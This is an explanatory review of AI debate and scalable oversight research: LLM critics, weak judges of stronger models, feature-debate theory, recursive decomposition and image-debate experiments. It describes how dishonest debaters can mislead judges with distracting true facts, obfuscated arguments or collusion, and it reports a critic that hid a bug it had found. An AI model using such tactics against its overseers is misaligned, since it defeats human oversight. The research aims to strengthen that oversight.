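In early work, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts so that human evaluators could find more flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). People who had the model's help found about 50% more flaws. They also found the intended flaws 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models may also have detected flaws that they left out of their critiques, and a debate judge can only use the flaws an opponent mentions.

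McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and made fewer false reports.

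### Does a critic help a weaker judge?

In both of those studies, the critic was helping people. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic would help a weaker AI model judge a stronger one. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle shows examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and the weaker model, acting as judge, decided whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private evidence to reveal.

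The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They measured performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. Accuracy can overstate how well a judge tells the two apart. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%, because the judge never catches an error.

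| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong answers accepted in consultancy | Wrong answers accepted in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
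| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The last two columns are percentages of all the answers judged. Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. They rejected correct answers about as often as before, but for training it is more valuable to reduce wrong acceptances than wrong rejections. Plain accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points. In the last two pairings, debate made no reliable difference.

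The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer and test the answer independently. In some full debates under this prompt, the judge invented bugs in correct programs that both debaters had approved. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy and about as well in debate, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The researchers consider this smaller gain the more reliable estimate.

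On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no reliable difference for the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse. This consultant solved the problem separately and defended its own answer. In the reading experiments with trained debaters, two consultants had provided most of the benefit of debate, but they argued for opposite answers. Two models that each defend their own solution may make the same mistake, and neither is asked to look for it.

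### When the judge can use a critique

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. The table below shows how often critics objected to wrong and correct answers, calculated from the study's counts. It also shows how often the judge did some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

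| Debaters and judge | Critic objected to wrong answers | Critic objected to correct answers | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 1% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 49% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73% | 5% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 4% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 63% | 16% | 67% | 53% |

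Every critic objected far more often to wrong answers than to correct ones, which is some evidence that lies are easier to refute than to defend. All the debaters were also better at checking answers than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging 76–91% of proposed solutions correctly. That wasn't enough to make debate useful, because in the last two pairings the judge was already about as good as the critic at checking an answer without any debate.

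These two judges also checked less when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge often treated the critic's opinion as more testimony and decided whom to believe. The checking rates may be unreliable, since they come from Claude Opus's labels on samples of the transcripts, and no person tested how reliable those labels were.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the five pairings can't show which one matters more. A further test suggests that the critic's advantage over the judge matters a lot. The researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the same 122B model that was debating. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 69% to 81% in consultancy but stayed at about 83% in debate. The gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points.

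In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. These judges seem to have gotten their accuracy from the critic and added little to it. If so, an overseer could have done nearly as well by adopting the critic's verdict.

A critic can help a model that is stronger than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models criticised the work of stronger ones, and the stronger models improved. A stronger model may be able to ignore bad advice, which a weak judge is less able to do.

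### Two debates

In one of the logic puzzles, every example turned a small grid into a 20-by-20 grid that contained the original. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed an answer with 165 of its 400 cells wrong, and the judge accepted it in consultancy.

In the debate, the critic noticed that the answer's bottom-right corner was an exact copy of the original grid, and that an example of the same size had no such copy there. But it couldn't say what the corner should contain, so it dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge then compared the answer with the examples, concluded that the original grid should appear only once, and rejected the answer. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic's observation with prompting this check. That is plausible, and would mean that the dropped objection helped the judge more than the critic's verdict did. But the judge wrote that the critic had failed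 to notice the duplicate, so the judge may have found the problem unaided.

A programming debate between the gpt-oss models went wrong. The task was to find the fewest grid points that must be blocked so that no path of single horizontal or vertical steps leads out of a circle of radius *n*. The program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four. This gives the right answers for 1, 2 and 3, the examples in the problem, but for 4 it gives 16 instead of 20. Twenty points just inside the circle can each be paired with a different neighbour just outside, and at least one point in each pair must be blocked.

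The critic's opening statement said only that it disagreed. In its first speech, it claimed that the program multiplied *n* itself by four and would print 12 for an input of 3, but the program prints 16. The proposer corrected this, but the critic repeated it and added that the program would print 0 for an input of 0. This was also false, because the program has a special case that prints 1. The judge saw that the critic had misread the code and declared the program correct with 99% confidence. The judge took the "expected" answer for an input of 10 from the proposer's own formula.

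According to the study's summary of this debate, the critic had found a genuine counterexample and the special case did not exist, but the code in the full transcript contains the special case. The critic was right that the program failed, but gave false reasons. The judge correctly rejected those reasons, then wrongly inferred that the program worked. A failed rebuttal shows only that one objection was bad, and a judge who treats it as proof that the answer is correct can do worse than if nobody had objected.

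### Replies after the first critique

In a full debate, the proposer can answer the critique and the critic can respond. Elasky and colleagues tested what these replies added by also having the judge decide after seeing only the proposed answer and the first critique. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the replies 94–99% of the time. In the Gemini pairing, the replies changed one verdict out of 120. The whole gain came from the first critique, and stopping there cost between a quarter and a half as much as a full debate.

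Replies changed more verdicts in the smallest pairing, where the judge was Qwen3-4B. They turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections. The proposer's extra speeches thus made the judge more likely to accept, but its error rate hardly changed.

Replies may have done so little partly because there was little for them to correct. The critic in the larger Qwen pairing raised false objections to only 3.5% of all answers, so a proposer who rebutted every one could have corrected at most that share of verdicts. Critics also didn't always heed a correct reply. In one programming debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the output was wrong. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the faulty trace.

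None of these models had trained against each other. A critic rewarded for winning might learn to invent more convincing objections, and adding a turn for replies during training could then matter more.

### Agreeing and conceding

A debater can also agree with its opponent or admit that it was wrong. The 2018 rules let a debater agree from the start but not switch later. Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can justify the admission. Without that condition, a debater could avoid every hard question by saying that nobody knows. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

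In Elasky and colleagues' design, the critic can agree with a proposed answer, and the judge can learn from that agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 was too suspicious of correct answers when it judged without the critic. When it could see the critic's opening, it accepted correct answers 33 percentage points more often and wrong answers 8.5 points more often. Being able to agree also makes the critic's objections more informative. In the larger Qwen pairing, 26% of all proposed answers were wrong, compared with 85% of those the critic objected to. If an opponent must object to every answer, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to rely entirely on its reasons.

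For this reason, another debate researcher objected that such a critic isn't an adversary and that the setup resembles an elaborate grader. Scalable oversight has to work with systems that are trying to win, and these critics weren't. The researchers accept that their version isn't adversarial, but defend it as a fairer comparison with open consultancy, since neither format makes a model argue for something it thinks is false. They plan to train models under both kinds of rules. Their results are still limited, because a judge that does well with a candid critic may do badly with one that always attacks.

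Training critics that may agree also risks collusion. If both debaters are rewarded for appearing honest, they can tell consistent lies, which is why Irving and colleagues keep the game zero-sum. Elasky and colleagues plan to give no reward when debaters agree on a correct answer and to penalise both when they agree on a wrong one. But when nobody knows the correct answer, the judge has to detect the shared error without either debater pointing it out.

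Forbidding debaters to change position also has a drawback, because it can stop them from telling the judge about a flaw they find. In another programming debate, the task was to build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program accepted anything from *n* upwards. The critic had already agreed with the program, but while preparing its speech it worked out that this limit was wrong. It then recalled its instruction to keep defending its position and told the judge that the solution was "fundamentally correct". The judge tried three points with a total of 3, found the bug, and ruled against both debaters.

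Irving and colleagues describe a variant that would reduce this pressure, in which a new pair of debaters takes over at each step. A debater that joins at step seven has no reason to defend a mistake its side made at step two. However, the judge would have to score each step separately, which can be much harder than deciding who won the whole debate.

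## Pointing out what the judge has missed or misunderstood

A rebuttal answers something the opponent has said. But a judge can also miss or misunderstand something that neither debater has mentioned, and then one of them has to notice and tell her. A subtlety is a true consideration that the judge wouldn't have found alone and that would change her verdict if she saw it.

A debater can point out a fact the judge has overlooked, such as the missing passport that seems to rule out Bali. The debater can also supply a fact that reverses the meaning of one the judge already has. Suppose a surgeon's patients die more often than those of any colleague. This counts against the surgeon until the judge learns that the surgeon is the best in the group and is therefore sent the others' most dangerous cases. The debater may also need to point out that the judge has misread the question, because a judge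 who has done so can weigh every fact correctly and still give the wrong answer.

A debater can often supply an overlooked fact in one sentence. But a half-finished explanation of a reversing fact can leave the judge further from the truth than before, as when she hears about the deaths but not about the referrals. A misreading is also hard to correct, because neither debater can see it unless the judge gives some sign of what she is thinking.

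### The debate about P and BPP

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes informal debates in which Irving and Askell ran into this problem, with experts debating and a layperson judging. One question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with their size. BPP contains those it can solve, also in polynomial time, if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake. Most theorists believed the two classes were equal, though nobody had proved it.

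The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. The organisers worried that the judge might spot the liar from tone of voice or from the time needed to invent an answer. So they had the debaters write the whole debate with minimal interaction with a layperson, and then showed the transcript to several others. Even the layperson who had been present thought the liar was honest, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but didn't know what the judge was thinking.

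Irving and Askell don't record what the misunderstanding was. Reading "probably equal" as "proved equal", for example, could have had this effect. The dishonest debater could then have said, truthfully, that nobody had a proof. The honest debater would have had no reason to dispute this true but irrelevant statement, and the judge might have taken the silence as a concession.

In the next debate, about quantum computers, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. This was only one debate, on a different topic, so the judge's questions may not explain the result. Letting the judge take part also brings back some of the clues that the organisers had tried to remove. One such clue is that liars tend to need more time. Michael and colleagues dealt with it by hiding both debaters' speeches from the judge until both were ready.

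### What judges' questions add

In that experiment, the judge could write up to 750 characters each round to ask questions or explain how she understood the debate. The debaters could see the probability she gave each answer. If the probability of the correct answer fell sharply, the honest debater knew something needed explaining, even if the judge didn't feel confused. The dishonest debater could use the same probabilities to see which arguments were persuading her.

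Even though judges could ask questions, they misunderstood the debated question in 17% of the debates they got wrong (about four debates). A judge who has misread the question usually thinks she understands it, so she is unlikely to ask about it.

The most direct test is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where human judges were no more accurate when they could ask questions. The researchers found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is most unsure of. They also ran a larger test with models as judges, using 400 story questions. GPT-4-Turbo commented after each round, and accuracy fell.

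The choice of task may explain part of this. The debates were about short stories, each question had two clear answers, and the researchers didn't list misreading the question among the causes of error. The honest debater's failure to address a judge's concern contributed to only 5% of the wrong verdicts. A judge's questions may help more when the dispute is about something like P and BPP, where a layperson can easily misunderstand what the debaters disagree about. None of these studies compared debates with and without judges' questions on such material.

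Questions have a different role in consultancy, where no opponent will supply the missing facts. In the same study, model judges became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy. The researchers suspect that judges who had seen more questioning were less inclined to agree with the consultant. But honest consultants also became less persuasive, so the questions may have made judges more suspicious without giving them much information. For human judges, it made no significant difference whether they questioned the consultant themselves or read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo had done so.

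Other experiments can't separate the effect of questions from the effect of having an opponent. Carro and colleagues included questions from the judge in consultancy but not in debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges could ask questions in both.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, explain why a good answer to a question may provide little evidence. They study a person questioning a single model, and count an exchange as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, when it breaks one. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, she has a 5% chance of finding the problem. If she asks what counts as a conflict, she has no chance, because the model can answer truthfully without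 revealing the problem. The answer may still help her do later checks properly.

### Agreeing on what the question means

A more direct remedy for misreading would be to have the judge restate the question in her own words before the debate begins. Each debater would have an incentive to correct any misreading that hurt its own side. A dishonest debater might try to talk her out of a correct reading, but its opponent would see the attempt and could object.

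This works best when there is a fact about what the question means. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the correct reading was whatever the question's writer had in mind. When someone asks a real system an ambiguous question, the best reading depends on her situation and her reasons for asking. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to ask her about these before they commit to answers. They see a risk that a debater will use this conversation to persuade her to accept a framing that favours its answer and harms her interests.

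Sometimes the judge understands the question but has a false belief about the whole subject. Carro and colleagues chose their questions with this in mind. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. A debate might change her mind about the policy without changing her belief that the aircraft never existed.

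After the debate, the researchers asked some people about a point the debaters had not argued about, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these questions was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The paper treats this as a sign that the correction carried over to other points, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size (*p* = 1.0). Accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on questions the debaters had argued about.

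### Feature debates

Debaters may not have time to tell the judge everything she has missed, even if they know exactly what it is. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses this problem with a simple model that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate.

A world is a list of features *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂, …), each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is the value of a function *f*(*w*), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Both debaters know the whole list, but the judge knows only how likely each possible world is.

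The debaters state their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time for *N* rounds, so that the judge sees 2*N* features. Her final estimate, *f̂*, is the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit what she has seen, weighted by their probability. The first debater scores

|*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|

and the second scores the negative of this, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying, because the judge can check any one feature and the opponent would direct her to a false one.

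If the answer depends on at most *N* features, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them whatever the other does, and the judge then knows the answer. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can be as high as 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the expected error is 1/2.

Two invented examples show how this happens. In the first, a bridge is safe only if all three of its supports are sound. They are, but the judge gives each only a 40% chance of being sound. In the second, a light is on if an odd number of its three switches are up. All three are up, so the light is on, but the judge gives each switch only a 10% chance of being up. The table shows how the judge's probability of the correct answer changes as she learns about more supports or switches.

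| Supports or switches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is safe | 6.4% | 16% | 40% | 100% |
| Light is on | 24.4% | 82% | 10% | 100% |

Suppose the debate about the bridge lasts two rounds. The honest debater shows the judge two sound supports. The dishonest debater, who says the bridge is unsafe, talks about the paint and the railings. The judge ends up 40% confident that the bridge is safe, so the dishonest debater wins with a score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The third support would have settled the matter, but the honest debater has no turn left to show it.

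Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair because one answer takes more arguments to prove than the other. If one support had been cracked, the honest debater could have proved the bridge unsafe in a single turn.

In this model, debaters can also answer with a probability. Both would then do best to say 40%, since that will be the judge's final probability. Training would teach them to predict the judge's final belief, which here is 60 percentage points from the truth.

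In the light example, each new fact reverses the meaning of the previous ones. Suppose each debater makes only one statement. If the honest debater speaks second, it reveals a switch and wins, leaving the judge 82% confident in the true answer. If it speaks first and reveals a switch, its opponent reveals another and brings her confidence down to 10%. The honest debater does better to open with something irrelevant to the light. Its opponent then does the same, and the judge's confidence stays at 24.4%, so the honest debater still loses, but by less.

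The last speaker wins in both orders. Kovařík and Carey propose swapping the speaking order as a test. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. In their model, the worst error under optimal play is at least half the gap between the two outcomes. For the light, the gap is 57.6 points, so the worst error is at least 28.8 points. However, passing the test doesn't show that a debate works. The bridge debate passes because it ends at 40% in either order.

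### True points that lead nowhere

The remarks about paint and railings were true. In the model, they don't affect the judge's estimate or use up the honest debater's turns, since each side has its own. They help the dishonest debater by letting it fill its turns without revealing anything that would help its opponent.

The dishonest debater gains more from a true problem that also has a true solution. The traveller's missing passport is such a problem if she can get one in two weeks. Kovařík and Carey assume that the problem and its solution are equally unlikely, so neither affects the judge's initial estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, that estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to point out the solution.

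Some problems take longer to explain away than to raise. Suppose the honest debater has ten turns, and needs three to make its case and two to deal with each problem. Making its case and dealing with three problems takes nine turns. If the dishonest debater raises a fourth problem, the honest debater can't finish its reply, and the wrong answer wins even though neither debater said anything false.

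Real judges are easier to distract than this ideal one. They may treat an irrelevant fact as evidence, as the 8B judge did when it could check only a few claims. People also have limited attention, so a remark about the railings may make them forget the supports.

### When a partial picture is good enough

Feature debates work better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence, as the advantages and drawbacks of a car roughly are. If the features are statistically independent given the true answer, each one multiplies the odds of "yes" by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the judge has heard. Both debaters should then present their strongest evidence, and the speaking order makes no difference.

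An extra round can still move the judge further from the truth. Suppose she starts at even odds, and each side presents one fact per round, strongest first. Three facts favour "yes", multiplying the odds by 4, 2 and 2, and two favour "no", each dividing the odds by 3. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. After one round, the odds are 4 to 3, or 57%. After two, they are 8 to 9, or 47%, so the judge wrongly favours "no". In the third round, the debater arguing "no" has no facts left, and she reaches 64%. The judge's error after any round depends on how much stronger the unused evidence is on one side than on the other.

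A debate can also stop early if debaters present their strongest evidence first, because each fact a debater uses is then no stronger than the one before. If the losing side couldn't catch up even with all its remaining facts as strong as the one it just used, more rounds can't change the winner.

Kovařík and Carey also consider questions in which each feature has at most half the influence of the one before, and they assume that each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. If *L* limits how much the answer can vary overall, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L* / 2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With *L* = 1, the error is at most 1/4 after four rounds and 1/16 after sixteen, so the debate can get close to the truth long before the judge knows everything.

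### What the model assumes about the judge

These results depend on a judge who knows the true probability of every possible world and updates without error. The bridge debate went wrong because the judge didn't expect the supports to be sound. If 95% of supports are sound and she knows it, she starts with an 86% chance that the bridge is safe and is right before anyone speaks. If she wrongly believes that only 40% are sound, the two-round debate will mislead her about most bridges. Kovařík and Carey warn that failures that are rare with an accurate judge might become normal with a biased one.

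The judge in the model also takes evidence at face value, as if the debaters had picked features without regard to which side they helped. A more suspicious judge could get the bridge right. If the debater who says the bridge is unsafe keeps talking about the railings, she could infer that no support is cracked, because the debater would surely have mentioned it. This reasoning helps less with the light, because no single switch proves either answer, and a debater could have a reason not to mention a switch whether the light was on or off.

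The other severe restriction is that debaters may reveal features but can't make general claims. If the honest debater could say that all three supports are sound, its opponent would have to name a cracked one, and the judge could check that support alone. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to debate's success.

Later theory shows how much time richer arguments can save the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, which is about 23 bits for a million gates. This holds even when the answer depends on every part of the input, as it would for a light that any of a million switches can turn on or off.

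## Narrowing the dispute to one point the judge can check

To narrow a dispute, a debater splits a claim into parts that together imply it, and the opponent picks the part it disputes. The debater then splits that part again, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. Whoever is right about that point wins the debate. For example, if a debater claims that all three supports of a bridge are sound, an opponent who disagrees has to say which one is cracked.

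### A disputed sum

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments and the judge has time to look up only one. The payments add up to 51,200, but a dishonest debater says 51,300. It then has to state the sum of the first 512 payments and the sum of the last 512. The judge checks that these two figures add up to 51,300. If they do, at least one of them is false, because two true figures would add up to 51,200. The honest debater points to a false one, and the dishonest debater has to split that half in the same way. After ten splits, the dispute is down to one payment, which the judge can look up.

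| Halvings | Payments still in dispute | Claimed sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,700 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,850 | 12,790 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 2 | 107 | 97 |
| 10 | 1 | 58 | 48 |

At the second halving, the dishonest debater splits its error of 100, overstating one quarter of the ledger by 60 and another by 40. This doesn't help it, because the honest debater can now attack either figure. At the end, the judge looks up one payment and finds 48 where the dishonest debater claimed 58. The judge's only other work is ten additions, which would rise to 20 for a ledger of a million payments.

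A true total holds up under the same process. If the honest debater says 51,200 and gives true figures at every step, its opponent has to dispute a true figure each time, and the last figure it disputes matches the ledger.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this kind of structure a recursive decomposition. It has a rule for combining the parts, which everyone agrees on before the debate, and a tree of parts, which the debaters usually build as they go. In the ledger, the rule is addition. For a conclusion that needs all of its supporting claims to be true, the rule is "and". A debater whose parts don't combine into its claim loses immediately. If each claim splits into *q* parts and there are *d* levels, the tree ends in *q*^*d* points, which here is 2¹⁰ or 1,024, and a good protocol avoids checking most of them.

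The judge's final check has to be exact. If the judge can only tell whether a payment is right to within 0.5, a dishonest debater could add 0.4 to every payment. This would raise the total by about 410 without making any single payment look wrong.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

Halving also explains why optimal debate before a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. A computer with only a polynomial amount of memory may still run for an exponentially long time, so the judge can't follow the whole computation. Suppose Alice claims that the computer gets from memory state *a* to memory state *b* in 2^*k* steps. Call this claim *R*(*a*, *b*, *k*). It is true exactly when

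∃*m*: *R*(*a*, *m*, *k* − 1) and *R*(*m*, *b*, *k* − 1),

that is, when some state *m* correctly fills the halfway point. Alice has to name *m*, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After *k* rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

Limited memory keeps the number of rounds manageable. If everything the computer keeps track of fits into *s* bits, it has at most 2^*s* possible states. A program that returns to an earlier state repeats itself forever, so one that finishes takes fewer than 2^*s* steps, and *s* rounds are enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the same decomposition, in which a computation of *T* steps takes log₂ *T* halvings.

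Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to 2^*n*. For *n* = 100, there are about 10³⁰ numbers to go through. Alice states how many primes are in the whole range and in the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 100 rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can test quickly. Alice's best strategy is to give the true count from the start, since Bob then has no winning reply.

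The theorem assumes that the debaters can work out anything. To choose the right half, Bob needs to know how many primes each half contains, and no real system could count them one by one. Narrowing fails if Bob knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, and it lets the designer choose a judging procedure that suits the problem. Every statement must have one exact meaning, and a complete memory state must fit into a statement that the judge can read. The dispute must end at a fact that the judge can establish without trusting either debater, so two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

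### Arguments that are harder to split

No rule like addition describes how many arguments combine their evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when a simple operation combines the evidence, but they are unsure whether it gives the right result in general.

Random processes cause a different problem. Suppose a debater predicts that a fair coin will come up heads a thousand times in a row. Its opponent can ask about any single toss, but heads is plausible for each one, even though the whole sequence is absurd. A dishonest debater could simulate the weather or an economy in the same way, choosing the random events so that the outcome is extremely improbable but every step looks reasonable and halving finds no false one. An honest debater might be able to name an overall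 quantity that develops implausibly, such as the proportion of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that a suitable quantity always exists, and they leave the problem open.

The last step may also involve concepts the judge doesn't know. In one of their examples, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake, and that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. By calling it the first, she accepts everything before it, so she can't later claim that the mistake is in an earlier step. Eventually the debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that this contradicts what she has accepted.

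Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy. They don't know how well people check reasoning about unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical. A judge might also follow every step but lose track of how the steps fit together.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The handwritten-digit experiment in "AI safety via debate" tested part of this idea. The judge was an image classifier trained on randomly chosen bright pixels. Two programs debated, choosing each pixel to reveal by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. When the dishonest program had to name its digit first, the judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels. For each image, the dishonest program could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best.

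| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit helped the honest program more than adding two pixels did. With four pixels, commitment raised its win rate by 25 points. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest program won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first.

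Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only bright pixels. The best evidence that a 5 isn't an 8 is a dark spot where the 8 would have a stroke, and the rules didn't allow the honest program to show one. Limiting what counts as evidence can therefore make particular lies harder to refute.

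Since nobody split a claim into parts, the experiment tests commitment and the choice of evidence but not the whole procedure. It also compares debate only with choosing pixels at random. A single program choosing the pixels might have helped the judge as much as debate did.

### Cat or dog

The informal cat-or-dog game is closer to real narrowing, because people argued in ordinary language. They could draw rectangles on the hidden picture to show which part they meant. Each debater could reveal one pixel, the only thing they couldn't lie about.

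One pixel is enough because the threat of revealing it makes most checks unnecessary. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he is admitting that she is right.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example in which a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat narrows to whether a small patch contains an edge, and nobody needs to reveal a pixel. Red, who is honest, says that the picture shows a dog and marks its long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be where there are only bricks. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red says there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, and draws a rectangle where the edge should be. The rectangle is all one colour,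 and Blue resigns.

Irving and Askell are wary of relying on the honest player's success in these games. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. An honest person can describe what they see, while a liar has to invent consistent details quickly. A trained AI might find this easy, so an experiment that let judges use such tricks would overstate the advantage of honesty. Pictures are also a favourable subject because every dispute about one can be narrowed to pixels, whereas it is much less clear what a dispute about a moral question could be narrowed to.

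### Debate and consultancy with images

A 2026 follow-up to the digit experiment added a comparison with a single adviser. It used pictures of digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles, plus a second version of each set altered so that simple statistical patterns no longer revealed the answer. Each picture was divided into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, one program named an answer and chose all four cells. Unlike the consultants in most debate experiments, it could name whatever answer the judge would find most convincing. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four cells and tried to make the judge doubt the answer.

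The researchers also varied how hard the programs optimised. At full strength, a program always made its best move. At lower strengths, it picked at random from its best few moves, and at the lowest it chose cells at random. The judge was a classifier trained on random cells. The table shows how often the program named the correct answer, which is what matters if people will later use the program without a judge.

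| Pictures | Cells chosen at random | Consultancy, full strength | Debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

In consultancy, stronger optimisation made the answers worse. A consultant that searches all 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36 can find a rare combination that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer. In debate, an opponent controls half of the cells and can usually spoil such a combination, so debate beat consultancy by 5 to 23 points when optimisation was strongest.

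But debate hardly improved on choosing cells at random. When both sides were equally strong, its largest advantage at any level of optimisation was 2.9 points. Random selection is hard to beat here, because the program named the answer that the judge found most likely on average over all possible choices of cells. Even so, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by preventing the program from exploiting the judge's mistakes. There was little sign that debate let the judge answer the harder questions that the PSPACE result suggests it could.

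The researchers then trained judges on the cells that the programs chose, so that the judges could learn to resist manipulation, and debate's advantage disappeared. On the digits, judges who could see the program's answer were right 94.4% of the time with consultancy and between 88.3% and 94.1% of the time with different forms of debate. These judges had mostly learned to accept the program's answer, but they rejected false answers often enough to keep the program answering truthfully.

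The study also found that when both debaters were allowed to name the same answer, neither had any reason to show the judge informative cells. In one version, where the judge saw the cells but not the answers, its accuracy on digits fell to 58%, about the same as with four random cells. The researchers suggest that the second debater should name its answer only after both sides have shown all their evidence.

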